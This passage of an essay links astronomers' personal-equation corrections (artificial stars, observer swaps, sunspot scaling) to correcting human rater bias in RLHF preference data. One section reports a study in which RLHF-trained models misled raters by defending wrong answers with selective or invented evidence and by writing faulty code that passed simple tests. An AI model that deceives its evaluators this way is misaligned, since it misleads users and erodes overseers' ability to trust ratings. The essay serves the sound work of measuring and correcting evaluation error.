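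The dates support Schaffer against Boring, since Hirsch and Wolf were measuring absolute equations more than fifteen years before Wundt's laboratory opened. Astronomers had good ways of managing the error before psychologists could explain it. But Schaffer's account makes astronomy look more self-sufficient than it was. Canales points out that Hirsch did physiological experiments himself and repeatedly asked physiologists for help. Psychologists also got some of their best-known methods from observatories. According to Schmidgen, Wundt modelled his pendulum apparatus on the astronomers' task and took over Hirsch's chronoscope experiment almost unchanged.

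### Does the error carry over?

An artificial star shows how an observer behaves when timing an artificial star. Let $c_j^{A}$ be observer $j$'s constant error on the machine and $c_j^{R}$ the error on real stars. If an astronomer measures the first and subtracts it from a reading of a real star, the result is

$$x_{ij} - c_j^{A} = t_i + (c_j^{R} - c_j^{A}) + e_{ij}.$$

The correction removes the constant error completely only if the two errors are equal. More crossings on the machine give a more precise value for $c_j^{A}$ but do not reduce the difference in brackets. If that difference is larger than the original error, the correction makes the reading worse.

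A committee in Paris collected data in 1933 that give a rough idea of how well such errors carry over. Chandon, de Volontat and Gougenheim (1933), in *Apparatus for Measuring the Absolute Personal Equation*, tested machines for use with the prismatic astrolabe, an instrument that shows two images of a star which draw level when the star reaches a fixed height. Observers pressed a key at that moment. The three members of the committee had also observed real stars in 1926, when they could compare their results with those from transit instruments. The table gives their errors in seconds, all of them late:

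| Observer | Artificial stars on three machines, 1933 | Real stars, October 1926 | Real stars, November 1926 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandon | 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| de Volontat | 0.19, 0.13, 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Gougenheim | 0.12, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

For Gougenheim the agreement is close. De Volontat averaged 0.17 seconds late on the machines. Subtracting this from his November result would have left an error of 0.01 seconds, but subtracting it from his October result would have made him 0.10 seconds early, a larger error than the original 0.07 seconds. The comparison is not a clean test, because seven years separated the two sets of measurements and the observers had used different keys. A key alone could add as much as 0.06 seconds.

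The committee sensibly reasoned that if only one observer's results were erratic, the fault might lie in how that person observed, but if several observers were erratic on the same machine, the fault was probably in the machine. They rejected a fourth machine whose results were more irregular than those from real stars. Its pedestal bent when an assistant leaned on it to read the scale, which visibly moved the images.

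### Known-answer items for raters

The counterpart of an artificial star is a known-answer item, a task whose correct answer the developers already know. They mix these items in with ordinary work and try to make them look the same, so that raters do not take special care over them. An item might be a mathematical solution with a mistake in one line, or two summaries, one of which contradicts the original article. Developers then compare the rater's judgement with the known answer.

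A rater who marks answers as right or wrong has two error rates. The false approval rate, $\alpha$, is the share of wrong answers that the rater approves. The false rejection rate, $\beta$, is the share of right answers that the rater rejects. Two raters can have the same overall accuracy but different error rates. Suppose each judges 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The first approves 80 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, while the second approves 98 of the right answers and 38 of the wrong ones. Both are correct 80% of the time, but the second is nearly twice as likely to approve a wrong answer.

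These rates can correct an overall result. If a fraction $\pi$ of the answers are really right, the rater will approve a fraction

$$q = \pi(1-\beta) + (1-\pi)\alpha,$$

and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{q - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta}.$$

If a rater approves 62% of answers, with a false approval rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 10%, the corrected estimate of the share of answers that are right is $0.32/0.60$, or about 53%. The correction cannot identify which answers are right.

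Estimating the rates precisely takes many test items. If the false approval rate is 30%, a test with 20 wrong answers will measure it with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With 200 wrong answers, the standard error falls to about 3 points. Few raters do enough work to justify so many test items, which is one reason to use methods that estimate error rates without an answer key.

An error rate also combines constant and variable error. A tired rater may approve wrong answers roughly at random, while another approves them mainly when they sound confident. Both can have the same false approval rate, but averaging across many similar raters would reduce only the random errors. Developers can look for the difference by including both confident and hesitant wrong answers in the test and calculating the false approval rate for each.

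Developers can use the results to reject applicants or dismiss a rater, much as Maskelyne did with Kinnebrook. They can follow Wolf and use the items for training, showing raters the correct answer after each attempt. Or they can follow Hirsch and keep the rater but correct the judgements. Training and measurement need separate items, because raters may remember the answers they were shown without getting better at the work.

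The answer key can be wrong too. If 5% of its answers are mistaken, a perfect rater will appear to make errors 5% of the time. Following the Paris committee's rule, developers should check an item when many otherwise reliable raters disagree with the key on it. But they should not change the key just to match the majority, because known-answer items can reveal errors that most raters share, which comparing raters with each other cannot do.

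### When wrong answers become more persuasive

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues (2024) measured how such errors change when a model is trained on human approval. The model answered questions about long passages in one task and wrote computer programs in the other. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether an output was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with known answers. Each group of people judged outputs from a model either before or after RLHF.

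Training made the models more convincing without making them better at the tasks. People's false approval rate rose by 24 percentage points on the questions and by 18 points on the programs. The trained model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and it wrote faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people used to check them. The time limit probably made these errors easier to miss, but raters in ordinary work also have limited time.

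A correction based on the earlier model's outputs would therefore be out of date. In the example above, suppose the developers measured the false approval rate as 30% before training and it then rose by 18 points, to 48%. If raters still approve 62% of answers and reject right ones at the same rate as before, the true share of right answers is

$$\frac{0.62 - 0.48}{1 - 0.48 - 0.10} = \frac{0.14}{0.42},$$

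or about 33%. Developers who kept using the old rate would put it at 53%.

RLHF changes a model's outputs in response to what raters approve, whereas a star's path did not depend on how astronomers had timed it. Known-answer items therefore have to include recent outputs from the model that raters are judging, particularly persuasive wrong answers. Old items with obvious mistakes would make the raters look more reliable than they are.

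### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Even on tasks with right answers, test items can differ from ordinary work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) had people insert bugs into code that a model had written. They also used code with errors that the model had made by itself. An inserted bug, like an artificial star, is useful because the tester knows where it is, but a reviewer who finds most inserted bugs may still miss many of the mistakes that models make on their own.

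The gap is wider between a mathematical solution and a poem. Some causes of error are likely to affect both. A rater who skims long responses will probably skim them whatever the subject, and one who confuses the two ends of a scale will do so on any subject. But a rater who cannot follow algebra may be an excellent judge of poetry, so it would be a mistake to correct that rater's judgments of poems with an error rate measured on algebra.

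Developers can partly test whether a rater's bias carries over to essays by measuring the rater on several kinds of checkable task. If the rater approves confident wrong answers at about the same rate in mathematics, history and programming, developers can reasonably expect some of the same weakness when the rater judges an essay. If the rate varies widely, they have little reason to apply any of these rates to essays. Even close agreement would be indirect evidence, because none of the tasks measures how the rater judges an essay.

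Some open-ended work contains parts that developers can check later. For example, they could ask raters for an overall judgement of a travel plan, then verify its train times and opening hours. That would show how often a rater liked a plan containing a serious factual error, but not whether the rater was wrong to prefer a quiet holiday to a busy one, a preference for which there may be no true value.

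The Paris observers could compare their machine results with real observations because transit instruments gave them another way to find the time. For a poem, the nearest substitute for such a check is usually a longer assessment by experts, which can show whether ordinary raters missed something the experts noticed. But the experts have constant errors and tastes of their own, so subtracting their scores from a rater's gives a relative personal equation, as Bessel's comparison with Walbeck did.

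## Designing the task so that errors cancel or disappear

Comparing two judges shows only how they differ, and an error measured on artificial stars may not carry over to real ones. In longitude work, astronomers avoided both problems by arranging the observations so that each person's error entered the result twice with opposite signs and cancelled, whatever its size. Later they adopted instruments that left the observer with less to judge.

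### Swapping observers

The difference in longitude between two places is the difference between their local times at the same instant. An observer at each station timed stars of known position to find the error of the local clock, and the stations then compared their clocks by telegraph. An observer who recorded stars late would think the clock was further ahead than it was, and so put the local time too early by the length of the delay.

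Suppose observer S works at the eastern station and observer P at the western one. Write $\lambda$ for the true difference, eastern time minus western, and $c_S$ and $c_P$ for their constant errors, with a positive number meaning late. They will find

$$D_1 = \lambda - (c_S - c_P).$$

Halfway through the campaign they swap places, which reverses the sign of the personal difference:

$$D_2 = \lambda + (c_S - c_P).$$

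The mean of the two results is $\lambda$. Half the difference between them is the relative personal equation, which the surveyors get as a by-product.

*Determination of Time, Longitude, Latitude, and Azimuth* (Bowie, 1917), a US Coast and Geodetic Survey manual, works through a longitude campaign from March 1896. G. R. Putnam observed at Atlanta and C. H. Sinclair at Key West for five nights, and they found a longitude difference of 10 minutes 19.645 seconds. They then swapped stations, and five more nights gave 10 minutes 19.884 seconds. The mean was 10 minutes 19.765 seconds, with a probable error of 0.007 seconds, meaning that chance should produce a larger error about half the time. Sinclair was recording stars 0.120 seconds later than Putnam. Without the swap, that difference would have shifted the result by about 180 feet, measured at the equator, however many nights they observed.

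The surveyors dealt with the telegraph's delay in the same way. A signal took about 0.17 seconds to travel between the two stations, partly through an undersea cable, so they sent signals in both directions and averaged the results. This works only if the delay is the same each way. Bowie advised against lines with repeaters, devices that relayed the signal, because repeaters used a separate mechanism for each direction.

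Swapping observers depends on a similar symmetry. If Sinclair had become 0.04 seconds slower between the two halves of the campaign, the mean would have been wrong by 0.02 seconds. A fault that stayed at a station when the observers moved would not cancel, because it would enter both halves with the same sign.

Measurements of the longitude difference between Paris and Greenwich show how large the errors remaining after observers swapped places could be. In 1854 a French and an English astronomer swapped once, and their results from twelve nights agreed closely, giving 9 minutes 20.51 seconds. By 1872 an American survey had found a difference almost half a second longer. According to the Royal Observatory, Greenwich's *Telegraphic Determinations of Longitude Made in the Years 1888 to 1902* (1906), two English and two French observers repeated the measurement in 1888, swapping places twice.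 The English found 9 minutes 20.85 seconds and the French 21.06, a gap more than ten times the probable error of the English result. Each team had used its own telescopes and calculated its own result, so errors from the equipment or the calculations could remain despite the swaps.

A repeat in 1892 gave 20.79 and 21.05 seconds. The two sides did not come close until 1902, when they got 20.932 and 20.974. Kershaw (2014), in *‘A thorn in the side of European geodesy’*, considers even that success far from clear-cut, and the English results from spring and autumn 1902 differed by 0.067 seconds. Without a second team, nobody would have had much reason to doubt the English figure of 1888.

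### Leaving less to judge

With a chronograph, observers no longer had to count seconds or estimate tenths of a second. They pressed a key, and a pen marked the moment on moving paper beside the beats of the clock. Belteki, in *Overseeing the Production of Space and Time*, a history of the Greenwich transit telescope, calls this a change from eye-and-ear to "eye-and-touch". But people still differed in when they pressed the key. The U.S. Coast and Geodetic Survey's *A Test of a transit micrometer* (1904) lists 59 differences between observers who used keys in the field, and 41 of those differences exceeded a tenth of a second.

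The transit micrometer, often called the impersonal micrometer, removed the key press as well. The observer turned a pair of small wheels to keep a movable wire on the star as it crossed the field of view. Electrical contacts signaled the chronograph when the wire reached fixed positions, so the observer never had to mark a moment. An observer could see the wire lagging behind the star and close the gap, whereas a late key press could not be corrected. The idea of a movable wire dates from 1865, and the Hamburg instrument maker Repsold built a successful hand-driven version around 1889.

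In 1891 the Prussian Geodetic Institute tested Repsold's instrument with four observers and found that the differences between them were about a tenth as large as with a key. The American test gave a similar figure for both beginners and experienced observers. Four of its 16 measured differences exceeded 0.1 seconds, but they came from short comparisons, and three involved beginners. The U.S. Coast and Geodetic Survey concluded that the real differences were probably below 0.05 seconds in every case, but the test was too short to show how far below.

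Later fieldwork gave stronger evidence. In 1907 surveyors using the micrometer linked Key West to Atlanta in six steps, arranged so that any difference between the two observers would build up. Their result differed from the established value by 0.055 seconds, or about 0.009 seconds per step. A difference like the one between Sinclair and Putnam would have built up to 0.72 seconds. The observers may have been better matched, but Bowie reports similarly small discrepancies from Texas, Alaska and the Midwest. By 1917 the Survey's usual programme was three nights without a swap, instead of ten with one, though Bowie still recommended a swap where surveyors needed the greatest accuracy.

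Even with the micrometer, an observer could habitually set the wire slightly to one side of the star. Some observatories cancelled this error with a reversing prism, as Christie did when setting up his artificial stars. At Georgetown, George Fargis photographed the transits, so nobody had to follow the star by eye. Hedrick used the photographs to check catalogues that other observatories had made by eye in *On the Variation of the Personal Equation with the Magnitude of the Stars Observed* (1896). Copenhagen University Observatory eventually automated its telescope completely. In *Impersonal Techniques of Transit Circle Observations*, Helmer writes that the telescope's light detector and two small computers left observers only to handle emergencies and do the later calculations.

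Developers make a similar change when they replace a rater's opinion of a computer program with an automatic check. They can't do this with a poem, because readers' reactions are what they are trying to measure.

### Rules for observers and raters

Rules can also reduce differences between people. According to Graham Dolan, who maintains a history of the observatory, the Admiralty asked George Airy in the early 1850s to formalise the regulations at Greenwich, and he produced 53 of them, dated 1853. Airy updated them in 1874. Belteki describes close control that extended even to the artist who drew the transit telescope. Airy's staff also routinely measured the telescope's faults and corrected for them by calculation. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, he often automated instruments to limit human error.

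Regulations like these could stop an assistant from inventing his own way of timing a star, as Maskelyne suspected Kinnebrook of doing, but they could not remove the involuntary differences that Bessel found.

Written criteria have much the same strengths and limits for raters. Developers can specify whether a factual mistake matters more than clumsy prose, or whether a refusal can ever be the better response. Raters who had understood the task differently should then agree more. But if the criteria reward thoroughness, all the raters may favour long answers more. In the earlier notation, such criteria reduce the individual departures $d_j$ while increasing the shared bias $b$. Better agreement between raters is therefore not enough to show that new criteria have made the judgements more accurate.

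### Shuffled cards and coded boxes

Surveyors comparing clocks by telegraph also tapped out signals at arbitrary moments instead of transmitting the clock's own beats. Someone then read from the paper where each signal fell between two beats. A person who habitually misread one part of the second would have repeated the mistake with every regular signal, but the irregular taps fell throughout the second, so the errors tended to average out.

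Charles Sanders Peirce, a philosopher who worked for the Coast Survey, used shuffled playing cards for a related purpose. In *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), Peirce and Jastrow tested the belief that people cannot perceive differences in sensation below a certain size. If so, people should guess correctly about such differences only half the time.

A balance pressed on the subject's fingertip. The operator either increased the pressure slightly and then reduced it, or did the reverse, and the subject had to say which. Increases were easier to feel than decreases, so including one of each in every trial made the two kinds of trial nearly equal in difficulty. The operator worked behind a screen and chose the order by the colours of a shuffled pack of 25 cards, so that the subject could not guess what the operator was likely to choose. The subject had to answer every time and rate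 his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that answering at all seemed nonsensical.

Peirce marked his confidence as 0 in 706 trials, but he was right in 436 of them, or 62%. Guessing would have given about 353 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 13, so luck is not a plausible explanation. He could feel differences without knowing it, and he would have missed them if "no difference" had been an allowed answer.

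The shuffling had a weakness because each set of 50 trials used exactly 25 cards of each colour, so someone keeping count could work out the next card near the end of a pack. Peirce and Jastrow found that Jastrow had unconsciously kept count and let it influence his answers. Choosing each trial by an independent coin toss would have prevented this, but the split would have been less even.

Forced choices can reveal faint preferences in raters too. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset with both ratings and comparisons, raters had a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where the two responses had received the same helpfulness score. But a rater who has no preference must still choose, and may do so based on something irrelevant, such as a response's position on the screen.

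Physicians borrowed the term "personal equation" for the bias of anyone who examined patients or samples, and they disagreed about whether to use one observer or many. In 1922 two American physicians said their results were sound because one technician had done 87% of the laboratory work. Others had several examiners check each other. The better choice depends on what the study needs to find. A single observer with a constant error can compare two groups of patients fairly if he does not know which patients are in which group, but he will misjudge how ill both groups are. Using many observers averages out their individual errors, but not a bias they share, and works best if they all examine the same patients.

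In 1913 A. W. Hewlett, a physician in Michigan, tested whether natural sodium salicylate, a drug for fever and pain, worked better than the synthetic version. Each of 82 investigators received ten coded boxes, five of each version, without knowing which was which. An investigator who was too optimistic would be equally optimistic about both versions, so the error would cancel when they were compared. The codes prevented a belief that the natural drug was better from affecting the results. The investigators could not tell the two versions apart.

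### Comparing responses fairly

Developers can combine several of these methods when they collect preferences. Randomising which response appears on the left or at the top is similar to swapping observers. *DIAL* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry model can include display order as an extra term. If $s$ is response A's lead in score over B, and $p$ is the rater's bias towards whatever appears first, the probability of choosing A is

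$$\sigma(s + p) \text{ when A comes first, and } \sigma(s - p) \text{ when it comes second.}$$

Balancing the order removes the unfair advantage to either response but, unlike the longitude calculation, does not give exactly the right answer. Suppose A leads by one point, so that an unbiased rater would choose it 73% of the time. With a position bias of 0.5, A wins 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second, an average of 72%. With a bias of 2, it wins 95% and 27% of the time, and the average falls to 61%. A reward model fitted to the pooled results would put A only 0.45 points ahead. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes the same shift towards an even split in model judges. Developers who recorded the order can estimate the position bias $p$ along with the scores and correct for it.

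Measurements of position bias in people vary. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which used comparisons in random order, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time, so a large average bias is unlikely, although individual biases in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points. People judging debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Judging a long debate places different demands on memory from comparing two short answers side by side, so developers should measure position bias on their own task.

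Without randomisation, researchers may be unable to tell position bias from real differences in quality. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses in the HelpSteer2 data, which would produce the same 5.1-point gap without any position bias. *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well models and people understand persuasion, had a similar problem. The correct answer came second in most of the examples that people saw, so choosing the second option could reflect good judgement rather than position bias. Exact balance is less important than randomisation. In tests of model judges, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that putting the possible scores in random order worked about as well as balancing the orders exactly.

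Randomising the order does not remove a bias toward a feature of the response itself, such as its length, because the feature is the same in either position. Swapping observers likewise did not correct for a fault in a station's equipment. In the comparisons for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, people chose the longer response 60.2% of the time. Some of that preference may be justified, because longer responses often contain more useful information, and the figure does not separate length from content.

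Hiding the names of the models prevents raters from rewarding a famous company or punishing one they dislike. Raters may still guess who made a model from a familiar way of opening or formatting an answer. Style can also affect raters who have no idea which model they are reading. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing models, warns that tone, formatting and the first few lines can influence votes. It treats many of these effects as ordinary features of human judgement that are hard to remove during collection. The site publishes its data partly so that other researchers can study these effects afterwards.

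When raters score responses one at a time, each rater should judge both systems, as Hewlett's investigators tested both drugs. Suppose raters' generosity varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If ten people score one system and ten others score the second, chance differences in generosity between the groups give the gap between the systems' average scores a standard error of $0.5 \times \sqrt{2/10}$, or 0.22 points. If the same people score both, their generosity cancels out, but any preference for one system's style remains because it affects only one of the two scores.

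Overlapping assignments let developers measure differences between raters later, although they do not cancel any bias. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) recommends having every rater compare every pair if the budget allows. For ten raters and 100 texts, that would take 49,500 comparisons. In a cheaper design, raters rank small groups of texts, and some texts appear in more than one group. Developers also need to give some groups to more than one rater.

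### What to record

Each page of the Coast Survey's records from the Atlanta campaign gives the station, the date, the observer and the person who kept the record. Without the observers' initials, the ten nightly results would have looked like two unexplained clusters about a quarter of a second apart, and nobody could have calculated Sinclair's difference from Putnam. A preference dataset needs similar information if anyone is to correct it later:

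| Record for each judgement | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| An anonymous code for the rater | Estimating how each rater differs from the others |
| The order of the responses on screen | Separating a bias towards a position from a preference for a response |
| The date and time | Finding changes in a rater's habits |
| Permanent codes for the prompt and both responses | Finding items that several raters judged |
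| The version of the written criteria | Telling a change in the rules from a change in the raters |

Averages cannot replace the individual judgements, because once several raters' answers become a single number, their differences are lost.

Public datasets vary widely in how much they record about the raters and the order in which responses were displayed. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, released in 2022, contain the chosen and rejected texts but no rater codes or display order, so researchers cannot use them to estimate any individual's bias. Each of the 33,000 conversations that the founders of Arena released in 2023 includes an anonymous user code, a time and the side on which each model appeared. But Arena's users write their own prompts, so two people rarely judge the same pair of responses, which makes their standards hard to compare.

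## Errors that vary with the object and over time

Astronomers who compared, tested or swapped observers usually treated each person's error as a single number, which was often good enough for one campaign. But the error turned out to depend on which star the observer was timing, and it changed from week to week.

### Bright stars and faint stars

By the 1890s, astronomers had noticed that observers tended to record faint stars later than bright ones. They called this the magnitude equation. Magnitude is a measure of brightness in which a larger number means a fainter star, and each step is a factor of about 2.5.

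Rogers had found something similar in 1867, when he and a colleague, Edward Tomlinson, timed five paper stars, one of them larger than the rest. The larger star shifted Rogers's readings by 0.036 seconds in one direction and Tomlinson's by 0.047 seconds in the other. A badly centred star would have shifted both men's readings in the same direction, so the difference must have come from the observers. But Rogers found no clear effect of this kind with real stars.

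The Georgetown photographs of transits provided a better test. Hedrick used them to calculate the corrections four catalogues needed at each magnitude. The table gives his average corrections, in seconds, for two of the catalogues. A positive correction means the catalogue put the stars' transits too early.

| Magnitude | Madison | Greenwich, 1889 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.017 | −0.017 |
| 2.0 | +0.011 | −0.011 |
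| 2.3 | +0.014 | +0.017 |
| 2.6 | +0.007 | +0.010 |
| 3.0 | −0.004 | −0.025 |
| 3.4 | −0.005 | +0.016 |

Leaving out the first-magnitude stars, Hedrick found that a change of about 0.015 seconds per magnitude would explain the Madison corrections. The Greenwich corrections have no such trend, but most of them are averages over only about ten stars. Hedrick thought the Madison observations were the better test because they used the same reference positions as the photographs and one person had made most of them.

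Stronger evidence came from an attempt to measure the distance to the Sun. When the asteroid Eros passed close to the Earth in 1900, observatories photographed it against reference stars whose positions came from transit observations. Hinks (1906), in *Solar Parallax Papers, No. 4*, compared those positions with ones measured on photographs from eight observatories. In most sets of positions then in use, faint stars were late by 0.015 to 0.020 seconds per magnitude. The reference stars covered about three magnitudes, so the faintest were roughly 0.05 seconds late relative to the brightest. On the celestial equator that is about 0.7 arcseconds, and the angle that gives the Sun's distance is only about 8.8 arcseconds.

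Photographs can have their own errors, and Hinks left out the plates from Algiers for this reason. The other plates mostly agreed, and he could think of no reason why eight different telescopes would share the same error.

Fritz Cohn had adjusted another set of positions to match observations made with a clockwork transit micrometer, and claimed this removed the magnitude equation. Hinks found that it nearly had for most of the stars, but for about half of the first list, covering the most important weeks of the campaign, faint stars were early by 0.017 seconds per magnitude. He tested several explanations, and none worked.

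### Why an offset does less damage

Suppose observer $j$'s error changes steadily with magnitude. If $m_i$ is the magnitude of star $i$ and $\gamma_j$ is the extra delay per magnitude, the reading is

$$x_{ij} = t_i + c_j + \gamma_j m_i + e_{ij}.$$

When the same observer times two stars, the interval between them is

$$x_{2j} - x_{1j} = (t_2 - t_1) + \gamma_j(m_2 - m_1) + (e_{2j} - e_{1j}).$$

The offset $c_j$ has cancelled, but the magnitude term remains. At 0.015 seconds per magnitude, an observer will record a ninth-magnitude star 0.105 seconds too late relative to a second-magnitude one, and observing on more nights will not reduce this error. The catalogue then places all its faint stars slightly too far east of its bright ones, even if one person made every observation. Anyone who later compares bright stars with faint ones could mistake this shift for a real pattern in the stars'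 positions.

As with offsets, comparing observers shows only how their values of $\gamma$ differ, not any delay they all share, so astronomers needed photographs. The formula is a simplification, since Hinks was fairly certain that the error did not follow a straight line.

Astronomers also expected the error to depend on a star's speed, since stars near the celestial pole cross the field slowly. An observer with a delayed reaction is late by the same amount of time for every star. But an observer who thinks a star has reached the wire when it is still a short distance away is early by the time the star takes to cover that distance. A star 60 degrees from the celestial equator moves at half the speed of one on the equator, so this error would be twice as large.

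An observer's magnitude equation could also change over time. One observer, Graham, made all the transit observations for a Cambridge catalogue from 1872 until early 1890. Bellamy (1912), in *Note on the Cambridge Magnitude Equation*, found almost no displacement between the catalogue's fainter and brighter stars in observations from the mid-1870s, but a displacement of 1.32 arcseconds, or nearly a tenth of a second of time, in observations from 1877 to 1879. The later figure depends on only 14 of the brighter stars, so its exact size is unreliable. Graham was going blind in one eye in his later years, and people who knew of his work believed he had switched eyes, but nobody had recorded when.

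### Rogers's daily measurements

Surveyors often compared their observers weeks before or after the longitude observations, assuming personal equations would not change in between. Rogers tested this assumption with about 8,000 observations of artificial stars. The difference between him and Tomlinson was 0.255 seconds on 23 November 1867 and 0.085 seconds on 22 June 1868. He estimated the probable error of a day's result at less than 0.01 seconds, so chance could not plausibly explain the change. A change of that size corresponds to about 250 feet of longitude at the equator.

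Rogers's knowledge of his own error was one influence on it. On 19 November, before he had seen any of his results, his error was 0.118 seconds. He read his first two results on 21 November, and by the 25th his error had changed sign. The following June he deliberately told himself that he was observing late, and his readings shifted by about 0.03 seconds. He concluded that observers might do best not to know their personal equations, though he admitted that expecting this effect could have helped produce it.

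His evidence for physical causes is weaker. Observing in "as painful a position" as he could manage changed his error by about 0.01 seconds on average, always in the same direction. Thirty hours without food changed it by about 0.03 seconds, but he fasted only once. To his surprise, extreme tiredness had almost no effect, although his error changed noticeably just after he woke from an exhausted sleep. Cold barely changed his error, but it seemed to change both his colleagues' errors by more than 0.07 seconds in a single trial each.

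If the error changed daily, astronomers could in principle measure it each day with artificial stars and subtract it. Rogers tested this on seven days by comparing himself with Tomlinson on both artificial and real stars. The averages were similar, at 0.093 seconds for artificial stars and 0.116 for real ones, but the daily values did not rise and fall together. On 17 June the artificial stars gave 0.110 seconds and the real ones 0.06, while on 22 June they gave 0.085 and 0.16. Seven days is a small sample, but the results give no evidence that a daily correction would have worked.

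### Counting sunspots for generations

Rudolf Wolf, who had tried to explain Bessel's early readings, devised the sunspot number in 1849. An observer counts the groups of spots on the Sun, $g$, and the individual spots, $f$. The number is

$$R = k(10g + f),$$

where $k$ is a factor that converts the observer's counts to a common scale. Hayakawa and Teague (2026), in *Carrington's Last Sunspot Drawing in 1870*, give a real example. On 23 December 1870 the English astronomer Richard Carrington drew three groups containing ten spots. With $k$ set to 1, that makes $10 \times 3 + 10 = 40$. Two other observers recorded six and eight groups that day. Since every group contains at least one spot, eight groups give a value of at least 88.

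The factor $k$ multiplies the count because someone who overlooks small spots usually misses more of them when the Sun has more. Astronomers find $k$ by comparing two people's counts from the same period. Clette and Lefèvre (2015), in *The new Sunspot Number*, describe how Wolf and his assistant Alfred Wolfer observed in parallel for 17 years. Wolfer used a larger telescope and counted the smallest spots, which Wolf left out. Multiplying Wolfer's counts by 0.6 matched them to Wolf's, so a count of 100 became 60. After Wolf died, Wolfer kept using this factor to continue the series on the old scale, and his successors did the same for over a century.

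Observers who lived generations apart have to be linked through others, much as Bessel linked himself to Struve. If $k_{AB}$ converts A's counts to B's scale and $k_{BC}$ converts B's to C's, then

$$k_{AC} = k_{AB}\,k_{BC}.$$

Errors build up along the chain. If four links each have an independent error of 5%, the final factor will have an error of about 10%. *New reconstruction of the sunspot group number since 1739* (2017) shortens the chain for a related series that counts only groups. It matches most observers directly to a few "backbone" observers with long records, and assumes that each person's ability to see small spots stayed the same for life. Hayakawa and Teague question that assumption. One backbone observer, Julius Schmidt, moved from Germany to Athens and changed telescopes several times. Schmidt also recorded eight groups on the day Carrington drew three, but a single day's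 counts are not enough to tell which of them had changed.

A drifting reference observer does more damage than a drifting ordinary one. The Zürich observatory closed in 1980, and a station at Locarno, also in Switzerland, became the reference. Each month the data centre in Brussels recalculated every other station's factor to match Locarno. If station $j$ counted $W_j$ and Locarno counted $W_L$, this amounted to

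$$k_j = \frac{W_L}{W_j}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k_j W_j = W_L.$$

If Locarno counted 10% too high for a month, every other station's factor rose by 10%. Averaging more stations could not correct the error, because the calculation had already scaled their counts to match Locarno's.

Researchers found the drift by comparing Locarno with the rest of the network. Many stations seemed to be changing together relative to Locarno, so it was more likely that Locarno had changed. *An Assessment of Sunspot Number Data Composites over 1845-2014* (2016) reports that the factor relating Locarno to the network fell from 1.15 in 1987 to 0.85 in 2009. Measurements of the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere that responds to solar activity, supported the correction independently of sunspot counts.

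The revised series, released in July 2015, removed the Locarno drift and corrected a jump in 1947, when the director at Zürich, Max Waldmeier, appears to have begun systematically counting each large spot as two to five spots. The third main change, according to *Solar cycle prediction* (2019), was a 14% increase for 1849 to 1864. The revision also dropped Wolfer's factor of 0.6, which raised every value by two thirds but only changed the unit. Clette and Lefèvre find no long-term rise in the strength of solar cycles in the new series.

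Astronomers still disagree about some of these corrections. The revised series corrects for an 18% jump in 1947, while other analyses put the jump near 12%. *Scale Transfer in 1849* (2022) recalculated the numbers for 1818 to 1848 from the original observations. *A Possible Problem with the Sunspot Number* (Svalgaard, 2025) reports another mismatch, between the sunspot number and the Sun's microwave radiation from July 2014 to December 2015. The data centre has not released the individual reports it has received since 2011, so nobody outside it can check whether one of the observers caused this mismatch.

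Observers may also adjust their counting to match the reference. *Sunspot Observations by Hisako Koyama* (2019) notes that some compare their past counts with the published numbers and, if theirs are low, start counting smaller spots. This improves agreement within the network but makes an error in the reference harder to detect. Raters could do the same if developers regularly tell them how far their ratings are from the group's.

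### Traits and states

A rater's bias can be a steady trait, such as always preferring formal prose, or a passing state, such as losing patience with long answers late in a shift. Averaging the rater's judgements over several months gives a reasonable estimate of the trait but hides changes of state.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) set out a way to look for such changes. They define a rater state shift as a sustained change in a person's mood, attention or self-regulation that comes partly from working conditions. They are mainly concerned that raters under prolonged strain, for example from reading about abuse or suicide, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

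Suppose raters would normally prefer such a response with probability $p_0$. If they make a fraction $f$ of their judgements in a shifted state, and the shift raises the probability by $\delta$, the pooled probability is

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta.$$

With the illustrative values $p_0 = 0.5$, $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, it rises from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits this exactly will score the supportive response about 0.12 points higher than the alternative. In the ideal case, RLHF then multiplies the odds of producing that response by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

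Raters who work for the same company often share a schedule, rules and a source of prompts, so their states may change together. This similarity reduces the information their judgements provide by a factor called the design effect, $1 + (n-1)\rho$, where $n$ is the size of each group and $\rho$ measures how alike its members' judgements are. With groups of 200 and $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. Correlation does not change the average shift $f\delta$, but it makes that shift harder to measure and keeps temporary changes from averaging out.

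The framework makes five predictions. Raters' preference for unconditional support should grow with their exposure to distressing material. The trained models' supportive style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on factual questions. Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on the distressing prompts. Affected models should spend more of each response on reassurance before offering practical help, and should refuse less often when a prompt falls between a safety problem and a request for support.

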